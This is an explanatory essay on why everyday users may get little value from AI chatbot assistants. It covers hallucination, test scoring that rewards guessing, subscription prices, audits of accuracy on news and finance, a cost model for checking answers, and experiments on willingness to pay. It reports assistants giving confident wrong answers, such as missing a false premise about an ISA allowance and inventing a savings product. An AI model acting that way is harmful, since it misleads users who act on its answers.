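# Why everyday users may find AI chatbot assistants of little value: reliability, accountability and willingness to pay

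## What the argument says and which products it concerns

An AI chatbot assistant, or assistant for short, is a general-purpose chatbot that a company offers to the public and that runs on a large language model. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Users type or speak requests in ordinary language, and the assistant answers in kind, usually within seconds. They may ask for a fact, a recipe, a politer version of a letter to the landlord or advice about a quarrel. On some plans, the assistant can now also carry out tasks in a web browser.

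Some observers think AI chatbot assistants are worth little to ordinary people. They point out that the answers can be wrong, that nobody compensates users for the harm when they are, and that people seldom have an everyday task they would want a chatbot for. The argument concerns private individuals who choose these products for themselves. A firm that buys assistants for its staff can train them, check their work and spread the price over many hours of use, so evidence about firms is of little help in judging what an assistant is worth to a household.

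### Why an assistant can state falsehoods fluently

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which, and it uses those likelihoods to build an answer piece by piece. A false sentence can be as likely as a true one by that measure, so the model can produce a plausible falsehood in a confident tone, which is usually called hallucination.

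In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Birthdays are hard for a model because they follow no pattern it could learn, so it has to memorise each one. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

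Later training could in principle teach the model to decline such questions. But most tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model loses no points by guessing. Kalai and colleagues blame fitting models to text, and then this scoring, more than word-by-word prediction itself, noting that people also produce one word at a time.

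Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be cured. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input with evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Neither result shows how often models hallucinate on everyday questions, and a model that must fail on some input might still almost never be wrong about something like oven temperatures.

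### What the companies sell, and for how much

All three companies offer a free version of their assistant, with limits or advertising, and a paid plan, which is a monthly subscription to the same assistant with more capacity or features. Their prices have settled at similar levels.

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists the standard ChatGPT plan at $20 a month, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three prices for the top plan, including a new $500 option. The cheap plan, Go, started at $8 in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Lindy's *ChatGPT pricing*, a software vendor's guide recent enough to include the $500 option, still lists Go at $8. The Gemini prices come from Google's *Get more out of Gemini* as of early December. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists Claude Max at $100. The remaining prices come from two independent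 price guides: NoCode MBA for Pro (October) and AI Toolbox for Ultra (November).

| US list price per month, late 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free version | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cheap plan | Go, $8 | AI Plus, $4.99 | none |
| Plan near $20 | Plus, $20 | AI Pro, $19.99 | Pro, $20 |
| Costlier plans | Pro, $100, $200 or $500 | AI Ultra, $99.99 or $199.99 | Max, $100; Ultra, $200 |

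Cheap plans can cost even less outside the United States. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison notes that OpenAI first tried Go in India at 399 rupees, about $4.40. Advertising also helps fund the lowest tiers. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements in the free version and in Go, but not in Plus or higher tiers.

The free versions are fairly generous. Claude's includes web search, voice and memory of earlier conversations, and Gemini's includes Deep Research, which gathers material from many websites into a report. Lindy lists text chat in the free version of ChatGPT as unlimited. However, the free versions tend to lack the strongest models. Anthropic gives free users its Sonnet and Haiku models and keeps Opus for subscribers. Fable, which is more capable still, is included in the Max and Ultra allowances and is available on Pro for extra credits. Tests of a company's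 best model therefore do not show how often most of its users encounter errors.

It is also hard to tell from a subscription how much the buyer values the chatbot, because some plans include other products. Google AI Pro comes with 5 terabytes of storage, a YouTube subscription that removes most advertisements, and 30 days of recorded events from home cameras. Someone with a large photo collection might pay $19.99 for the storage and never open Gemini. Buyers of the most expensive plans are hardly ordinary users (OpenAI describes ChatGPT Pro as a plan for "AI power users"), so most people are choosing between the free version, a cheap plan and a plan near $20.

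### The argument in six steps

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for something. A weekly user is a person or account that the company counts as having used the product at least once in a given week.

1. An assistant's answers are unreliable.
2. No one bears consequences for the errors.
3. Everyday life offers few occasions to use an assistant.
4. So the assistant is worth little to an ordinary user.
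5. So that user will not pay for it.
6. So adoption stays limited.

Critics tend to make only part of this argument at a time. *AI addicts won't make better workers*, a column in the Oman Observer, calls the results of Google's AI search "maddeningly unreliable, even for simple queries". It adds that weeding out the early ChatGPT's fabrications took longer than an ordinary keyword search. The newsletter of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 accuses OpenAI of wanting protection from liability for bad medical or legal advice while still earning money from the people who seek it. Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, has found real uses for chatbots, such as recalling a word on the tip of her tongue, but she can usually find the word with Google if she tries hard enough.

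The technology analyst Benedict Evans came closest to making the whole argument in *The AI summer*, in July 2024. He wrote that most people who had tried ChatGPT had either played with it once or twice or went back only every couple of weeks. He thought the chatbot looked like a finished product but was not one, because its output might not be useful in that form and might be wrong.

Step 6, the last step, can now only mean that people's use of assistants stays shallow or unpaid. Its plainest reading, that people do not use them, no longer holds because more than a billion people now do. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports about 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. However, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts anyone who sends one message in seven days as an active user, and Radar Digital's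 *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that a person with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. Polls avoid this double counting and also find wide use. In Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, about 35% of US registered voters said they had used ChatGPT in the past week, and 24% said the same of Gemini. By 2026 Evans had moved to the shallow reading, describing use in *How will OpenAI compete?* as "a mile wide but an inch deep".

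### Why value, payment and use are separate claims

The links from little value to no payment, and from no payment to little use, are weaker than the word "so" in steps 5 and 6 suggests, mainly because there is a free version.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose the free version is worth $30 a month to somebody, over and above what a web search or a friend would have provided, and a $20 plan would be worth $40 to the same person. The plan adds $10 of value and costs $20, so the person declines it. Anyone who looked only at subscriptions would count this person among those for whom the assistant is worthless. In general a person with access to a free version subscribes only when

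value of the paid plan − value of the free version > price of the plan.

Step 4 concerns the two values on the left, and step 5 concerns the difference between them. That difference may shrink as the free version improves, so companies could lose subscribers by making the assistant more valuable.

The bar for use is even lower, because people will use a free product whenever its advantage over the alternative justifies the effort of opening it, which may be very little. Someone who asks an assistant for a forgotten word once a week, and could have found it by searching, counts as a weekly user even though the assistant is worth only pennies to them. So a low number of subscribers is weak evidence for step 4, and a billion users are weak evidence against it.

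In an experiment reported in *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate answers from four unnamed models and bid for access, under auction rules designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. The participants told the answers apart and had consistent style preferences, but they did not bid significantly more for the answers they rated higher. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also compared models with one another, so it doesn't show what people would bid to have any assistant at all.

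The benefit users perceive in an assistant can differ from its real benefit. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports experiments in which people worked alone when they expected that to be faster and used AI when they expected the reverse, but overestimated what AI would gain them on simple tasks. Frequent use is therefore good evidence that people believe an assistant helps them, but whether it does is a separate question. Step 4 might be true of the real benefit and false of the perceived benefit, and people decide whether to pay based on the benefit they perceive.

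### What would count against each step

Both sides agree that assistants make mistakes. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 81% of respondents said they had encountered inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, but only 19% said they had encountered it quite often or very often. Surveys like this cannot count errors that people did not notice. Evidence against step 1 would have to show that wrong answers are rare on the questions ordinary people ask, or that people can tell in advance which answers they can rely on.

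Step 2 would fail if makers compensated users for harm, or if courts regularly made them do so. A missing remedy also lowers a product's value only if users would be better off with one. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) gives some reason to think they would. It reports an experiment on markets for expert services, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. When language models replaced the experts and no liability rule applied, consumers were worse off. Under a rule that forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem, prices fell and consumers gained. Those services were paid, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a free answer about a dishwasher.

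Records of frequent private use would be evidence against step 3. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a study of 1.58 million ChatGPT messages, reports a shift from work towards personal matters. However, White's point concerns whether a search would have served as well, and message counts cannot show that. The strongest counter-evidence would be people using chatbots for tasks they used to pay for or leave undone.

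The most direct evidence against step 4 would be people turning down a fair sum of money to give up their assistant for a month. Measured time savings would also be evidence against it, provided the measurement includes the time people spend checking answers.

If a large share of individuals paid for AI assistants out of their own pockets, that would count against step 5. That share should exclude business seats and give less weight to plans bundled with storage or television. People's reasons for declining to use AI also matter to this step, because the argument predicts that distrust will be prominent among them. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), distrust was the leading reason only for companionship. The leading reason was concern about data use for personal advice, a preference for doing the work themselves for creative tasks, and cost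 for information, coding and work tasks. The finding about cost is a problem for the argument, since someone who objects to the price may well see some value in the product.

Step 6, in its revised sense, can be tested by looking at whether more people use an assistant daily and whether each of them sends more messages over time. Non-use is harder to interpret than it seems. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports the reasons given by 373 Italian non-users. About 60% abstained by preference or because they saw no use in a chatbot, which fits the argument. The other 40% did not know that chatbots existed or did not know how to use one, and most of that group wanted help understanding and using them.

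## How often assistants are wrong, and what reliability means

Step 1 of the argument, that an assistant's answers are unreliable, can be true in one sense of "unreliable" and false in another. The simplest measure of reliability is the error rate, the share of answers to a stated set of questions that are wrong in a way that matters. If someone asks for a hundred cooking times and gets 96 good ones, the error rate is 4% and the average accuracy is 96%.

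Average accuracy doesn't measure consistency, which is whether an assistant keeps giving the same answer to the same question. For example, someone might ask how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and get sound advice, then ask again a few days later in slightly different words and get dangerous advice.

Calibration is the match between how sure an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. If an assistant names the plants in garden photos and gives each name 80% confidence, it is well calibrated when about eight in ten of those names are correct. An assistant that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its answers sound suitably unsure.

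Predictability is how well the user can tell beforehand which questions the assistant will get wrong. Someone who has learned that an assistant always converts cups to grams correctly but miscounts the eggs in a photo will use it for the conversion and count the eggs themselves. An error rate of 4% does this user little harm if all the errors involve photos, but more if they could occur on any question. When people call a tool reliable, they usually mean that it is both consistent, giving correct answers across repeated tries and rewordings, and predictable, so they know when they can depend on it.

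### How a small error rate adds up

If each answer has a 96% chance of being right, and the answers are independent of one another, then

chance that n answers are all right = 0.96ⁿ.

If an assistant makes an average of two errors per fifty questions, the chance that every answer is right is about 66% over ten questions and about 13% over fifty. A person who asks one question a day therefore has a one in three chance of getting at least one wrong answer within ten days, and will very likely have had one after seven weeks.

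Whether this matters depends on the task. If someone asks ten unrelated questions and gets one bad answer, the other nine are still just as useful. But a single bad connection can spoil a ten-stage rail journey.

Real errors are not independent, because some questions are harder for a model than others. Suppose people ask 25 kinds of question equally often, and an assistant always fails on one kind and never on the rest. The error rate is still 4%. But a person who never asks the kind it fails on will see no errors in fifty questions, while a person who asks only that kind will see fifty. The average is two errors per fifty questions, as before, but most people see fewer and a few see many more. This may be one reason people's accounts of the same product differ so much.

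### Easy questions, asked many times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured both the average accuracy and the consistency of 18 models. They put together 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants that require the same skill. The team put every question to each model six times, without web search or other tools. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers.

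| Model, at its highest tested effort setting | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged only 86% when all 16 tries at a question had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. It would have fallen to about 70% if the tries had been independent, but repeated tries at one question tend to succeed or fail together. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only on some tries.

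Failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail close variants of it. In most groups where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it had trouble with only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. A user who has watched an assistant count three trays of mugs correctly therefore can't conclude that it will count the fourth correctly. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, so agreement between two assistants is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it may seem.

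Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), and many of the miscounts were off by only one. The nine best models answered every question correctly in 83% to 97% of the text-only groups, compared with 64% to 89% of the groups with pictures, so people who only type their questions can expect better results.

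Four people tried each original question once, using only pen and paper, and 90.8% of their answers were right. So on a single try the best models did better than a typical person. Nobody tested people on repeats and variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. Perhaps more important for users, people and models struggled with different things. In the larger pool from which the team selected its questions, people were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematics and logic, while models showed the reverse order. A user who judges how risky a question is by how hard it looks will therefore tend to trust the assistant where it is less reliable.

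These figures do not give the error rate for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Error rates on a random set of equally simple questions would presumably be lower. The selection probably distorts the newest models' results less, since 16 of the 18 came out after the team finished collecting questions. An assistant with search and other tools might also do better than the model alone.

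However, most people use weaker models than those at the top of the table. Of the models in Claude's free version, Sonnet answered all 16 tries correctly for 68% of the groups and Haiku for 42%. Those figures are for the highest effort setting, at which a model works through a problem at length before answering. On low effort, Sonnet's figure fell to 35%.

### Questions about the news

Google's researchers wrote their questions to expose weaknesses. Several organisations have instead audited assistants on things the public asks about, most often news. Their results vary widely, largely because they count different things as errors.

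The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the search assistant Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added a slant that was not in the source.

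Almost half of the answers (45%) had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was significantly flawed in 31% of answers, for example because a link did not support the claim, so an answer could count towards the 45% even if its facts were right. The prompts also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder. For someone who just wants to know what happened, the more relevant figure is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, including misquotation. That figure ranged only from 18% to 22% across the four assistants, although Gemini had by far the worst overall result because of its sourcing.

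One in five is still a lot, and some of the errors were glaring. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one of the broadcasters that he was the current pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. But users could learn to expect more errors when the facts keep changing. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, a number that had kept changing.

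The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own answers allow a rough comparison. In six months, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers, and the methods differed a little. The first round also used paid versions of three of the four assistants, while the second used only free ones, so the underlying models may have improved more than these figures show. The EBU was still quoting its 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but the models tested are now several generations old.

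Assistants look much more reliable in a test from February 2026. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, each about a story the BBC had published that day. The chatbots could search the web, and failing to pick the correct option out of five counted as an error. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The best systems of 2022 had reached about 60% in an earlier test of this kind.

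Few people give an assistant five options to choose from, though. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. More than 70% of the errors in the main test arose during the search, when the chatbot found nothing useful or found an article on the same topic with different details. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, about ten points below the next-lowest language, and the chatbots often relied on English sources for them. Accuracy fell most when the researchers put a false detail in the question. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored 19% to 70% on these. People often misremember details, so this weakness may matter more in practice than the headline accuracy.

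Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) describes a study with harsher results. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of those answers failed.

The 36% and the 95.6% may be more consistent than they look, because a long answer contains many statements and a single false one puts it among the 36%. If an answer contained ten statements, each with an independent 96% chance of being true, it would include an error about a third of the time. Whether such an answer is bad depends on whether the error is in the part the user needed.

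Chatbots did well in a comparison with search engines, which many people would otherwise use. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They wrote 30 questions around falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

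Newer chatbots may still have trouble with false premises. Government propaganda tends to attract published rebuttals that a chatbot can find, but a small detail that somebody has misremembered seldom does. Such rebuttals made a difference in tests by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Several models that had at first been wrong about a fake picture or a miscaptioned video answered correctly after the charity published its fact checks. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its models through its developer interface, which differs from what ChatGPT users see.

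News is also a small part of what people want from assistants. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, cited by Advanced Television, 10% of respondents use chatbots for news.

### Questions about money, law and travel

Consumer advice is closer to daily life, and mistakes in it can cost users money. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (including whether it carried suitable warnings), then combined the marks into a score out of 100. Perplexity scored 71, Google's AI summaries 70, Gemini 69, Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55.

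A correct answer could lose marks for being unclear or for failing to suggest a professional, so a score of 64 does not mean that 36% of the answers were wrong. But some errors could have been expensive. The researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the limit for these tax-free British savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. ChatGPT also said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, which is untrue for British tourists.

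Which? later tested the free versions of five tools on 15 personal finance questions, when GPT-5.5 was among OpenAI's latest models. This time it published a separate accuracy score, which ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Overall scores ranged from 60% to 68%. Every tool in both tests scored lower overall in the second, but the questions and some of the criteria had changed, so comparing the scores does not show whether the tools had got better or worse. OpenAI said it got different results with ChatGPT's search tool switched on. Google objected, fairly, that 15 questions are not a representative sample.

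The tools did best on questions whose answers were easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth. They did badly on facts that had changed recently or varied by country. ChatGPT invented a savings product, Copilot and Google's summaries gave out-of-date rates of capital gains tax, and several tools described American insurance practice to a user who hadn't said they were in Britain. Users can avoid some errors by naming the country in the question, and can check the date of any rate or limit that matters. Neither test measured how well the same person would have done with an ordinary web search.

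### Why models guess

In many of these cases a better answer would have been "I don't know" or "Which country are you in?" Kalai and colleagues attribute the shortage of such answers largely to test scoring that rewards a lucky guess but not an admission of ignorance. Wrong answers lose no points, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that says "I don't know" when unsure will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Of the ten widely used tests the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

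Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself and to penalise errors accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. In principle the threshold could follow the stakes for the user, high for the dose of a medicine and low for a film quiz. The paper treats that as impractical for general tests, because the harm from an error differs so much between users and uses, and settles for stating some threshold openly.

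The proposal would not remove every kind of error. A model may miscount mugs with high confidence, and a chatbot may accurately report what the wrong article says. Web search helps when a model lacks information, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, scoring that doesn't penalize errors still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to find the answer.

Before that paper appeared, assistants had already become less likely to decline a question. They declined to answer 3% of the questions in the BBC's first test and 0.5% in its later test with the EBU. The EBU report also quotes NewsGuard's finding that the share of news questions chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained live web search.

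Companies have since pointed mostly to changes in the product around the model. In their replies to Which?, OpenAI stressed its search tool, which provides links that users can check, and Google stressed its reminders to double-check answers. At least one prominent new test, *Humanity's First Exam*, still uses the old way of scoring, which gives no credit for declining to answer, though that is easier to defend when the questions are meant to be simple.

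In the same test, models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their failures. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases that the researchers examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Anthropic's models may be better calibrated, but Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right. That count matters because users can't tell which answers to doubt if a model hedges all of them.

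### What step 1 can still claim

One version of step 1 is that assistants are often wrong. The audits support this for some subjects, such as developing news, elections and personal finance, at least for the models and free versions available in 2025 and early 2026. The claim looks false for simple typed questions put to the best current models, which answered more than nine in ten correctly even when the questions were chosen because other models had failed them. No audit drew a random sample of what people type into an assistant, so the error rate in ordinary use is unknown.

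The evidence is better for the other version, that errors are uncommon but hard to foresee. Users can learn some warning signs, including pictures, events of the past few days, rules that differ between countries, and details in their own question that they haven't checked. But these signs seldom show which answer is wrong, and a wrong answer may sound as sure as the correct answer to a nearly identical question. Better models make fewer of these errors, but the errors are no easier to spot. Users also have more reason to stop checking an assistant that is right 19 times out of 20 than one that is right 14 times out of 20.

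## What an answer is worth when it may be wrong

An assistant that gets one answer in twenty wrong is good enough for dinner ideas but risky for a tax return. How much its errors matter depends on how much a right answer would help the user, how much the user would lose by acting on a wrong one, and how easily the user can tell them apart.

A small decision model for a single question puts these quantities together. Let

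- p be the chance that the answer is right,
- b be the benefit of acting on a right answer,
- L be the loss from acting on a wrong one,
- c be the cost of asking, which is mostly the time it takes to type the question and read the reply,
- k be the checking cost, meaning the time, money and effort the user needs to find out whether the answer is right.

Everything except p is in dollars. Assume that a check catches every error, and that someone who catches one drops the answer and neither gains nor loses by it. Then

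value without checking = pb − (1 − p)L − c

value with checking = pb − c − k.

A user who checks every answer spends effort k each time, including the many times when the answer was right. Checking avoids an average loss of (1 − p)L per answer, where p is the probability that the answer is right and L is the loss from relying on a wrong one, so it is worthwhile when k is less than (1 − p)L.

The better of the two figures still has to beat the outside option, meaning what the user would otherwise do, such as searching the web, asking a friend or paying a professional.

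### A recipe and a tax question

The numbers in these two cases are invented. Someone wants a recipe for the vegetables in the fridge. A good recipe is worth $5 to them, a bad one wastes $1 of ingredients, and asking takes 50 cents' worth of their time. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, an unchecked answer is worth an average of 0.95 × $5 − 0.05 × $1 − $0.50 = $4.20. Bad recipes waste an average of 5 cents of ingredients per request, so if the cook values their time at $15 an hour, a check that takes more than 12 seconds isn't worth making.

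The same person then asks whether they can deduct an expense from their taxes. A right answer is worth $20, a wrong one leads to a $500 penalty, and looking up the rule costs $15 of their time. Using the answer loses them $6.50 on average ($19 − $25 − $0.50) if they don't check it, and gains them $3.50 if they do.

| Question | Chance the answer is right | Value without checking | Value with checking |
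|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 95% | $4.20 | $4.25 less the cost of the check |
| Recipe | 99% | $4.44 | $4.45 less the cost of the check |
| Tax | 95% | −$6.50 | $3.50 |
| Tax | 99% | $14.30 | $4.30 |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% adds 24 cents to the value of the recipe. It adds $10.80 to the value of the tax answer, because the user can now act on it without looking up the rule.

Nearly all of that $10.80 comes from the second half of the improvement. For the tax question, one more percentage point of accuracy is worth b/100, or 20 cents, to a user who checks every answer, and (b + L)/100, or $5.20, to one who doesn't. The user should stop checking when (1 − p) × $500 falls below $15, which happens once accuracy passes 97%. The step from 95% to 97% therefore adds only 40 cents, while the step from 97% to 99% adds $10.40. An assistant could improve for years without becoming much more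 useful for a demanding task, then become far more useful when its accuracy rises by another two percentage points.

For the recipe, the cook's alternative to the assistant matters more than the assistant's accuracy. If finding an equally good recipe on a trusted website takes time the cook values at $1, using the website is worth $4, and the assistant is worth 20 cents more. Even an assistant that never made a mistake would be worth only 50 cents more than the website.

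In *When will language models be good enough?*, Colin Raffel makes a similar point about quality in general. He finds it hard to imagine groundbreaking benefits from more capable models where current ones are already quite helpful. That view fits the recipe but not the tax question, where an assistant at 95% accuracy is not yet much help.

The model treats a 5% chance of losing $500 as equivalent to losing $25 for certain, but someone who would struggle to find $500 should keep checking even at accuracies above 97%. It also assumes that the user bears all of L, though compensation from the maker would reduce the user's loss. Finally, p is the chance that the assistant answers a particular question correctly, which may be far from its average accuracy.

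### Drafts and facts

The effort of checking an answer, k, varies greatly between tasks. Someone who asks for a politer version of a letter can judge it by reading it, as they would anyway, so k is close to zero. When the answer is a figure, users usually have to look it up because they can't judge it at sight.

In his January 2025 essay *Are better models better?*, Evans builds on this difference. Readers can see and fix mistakes in a draft email or a list of dinner ideas. He thinks this is why generative AI first found eager customers in software development and marketing. Programmers can test code, and marketers know their own product well enough to spot false statements about it. Often there is also no single right answer, only better and worse ones.

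Evans asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982, but ChatGPT gave a wrong number without a source. It still didn't produce the right number after Evans named the source, supplied the census document, explained where in it to look, and asked for a web search. His main complaint, though, was that he could not have known the number was wrong without doing all the work himself.

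In the decision model, Evans's complaint means that the check costs as much as the outside option. If doing the work yourself costs k and gives a sure answer, it is worth b − k. Asking the assistant and then checking is worth pb − c − k, which is always less. So for a question of this kind a checked answer is worse than no assistant at all. The assistant helps only if the user can afford to act on its answer without a check, and that requires

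k > (1 − p)(b + L) + c.

For the tax question, the right-hand side is $26.50 at 95% accuracy and $5.70 at 99%. If the person would have done the same $15 of looking things up without an assistant, they should ignore the assistant at 95% accuracy and trust it outright at 99%.

That makes Evans's conclusion a little too strict. He writes that an answer that is "perhaps more likely to be right" is useless to him because he needs one that is right. For an analyst who publishes figures, L may be large enough to make that true. Someone who is just curious about elevator operators loses almost nothing by believing a wrong number, so 99% accuracy is enough for them. Evans allows that models might one day be right 99.99% of the time, at which point it might no longer matter whether they understand anything.

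His test is also nearly two years old, and GPT-4o's failure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Claude's response at the time is still relevant, because it refused the elevator question, saying it would probably hallucinate. With a refusal like that, the user loses only c and goes to the outside option without risking L.

Many everyday requests produce answers that users can only partly check by reading them. A tenant who asks for a letter to the landlord can judge its tone, but may not know whether it gives the correct deadline for returning the deposit. People used to accepting drafts after a quick read may accept the deadline without checking it.

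A company can make facts easier to check by linking each claim to the page that supports it. In the July 2024 remarks described earlier, quoted by Willison, Evans also said that companies needed to build a lot of product around the model to manage its errors. Links are one such feature, but they were rare in a large collection of real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 cases, recorded up to October 2025, in which a user replied to an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. The assistant invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of these answers, but only 1.33% of them contained a web address. The records may not preserve every source that users saw, so the true share with links could be higher.

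### What people bid for a tool that makes mistakes

If errors reduce value as the model describes, people who have seen a tool fail should offer less money to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and the instructions another person had supposedly written, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The researchers had fixed the results in advance so that each participant saw one, three or five failures (an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%), either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. At the end, participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

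Participants then bid money the researchers had given them for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price (not their bid) and wrote instructions for the tool. As in Karim's experiment, the best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them. Participants did not learn whether their own attempts had succeeded until the end of the study, so they could judge the tool only from the demonstration.

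People bid less for a tool that failed more often. Mean bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both drops were statistically significant.

The paper does not include a benchmark for what participants should have bid, but a rough one is the demonstrated success rate times $0.50. Someone who expected that rate to continue and cared only about average winnings would bid this amount.

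| Failures in ten demonstrations | Mean bid | Rough benchmark | Bid as a share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 84% |

People bid less than the benchmark at every error rate. From the best tool to the worst, the mean bid fell by 22%, while the benchmark fell by 44%.

The low bids have other possible explanations. Participants wrote their own instructions and may have doubted that these would work as well as those in the demonstration. Writing the instructions also took effort, and some people dislike gambling even for cents. The rules capped bids just below $0.50, which would have lowered the average slightly if anyone wanted to bid more.

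However, effort and self-doubt don't easily explain why the bids varied so little. If participants deducted a fixed amount for effort, all three bids would fall equally and the 20-cent spread would remain. If they expected only 60% of their own instructions to be good enough, the benchmark would match the $0.27 bid, but it would predict $0.15 after five failures instead of $0.21. Caution about a small sample helps slightly, since someone who began with no idea how good the tool was might reasonably estimate success rates of 83%, 67% and 50% from the ten demonstrations, which narrows the spread to 17 cents. Perhaps some participants bid near the middle of the permitted range whatever they had seen.

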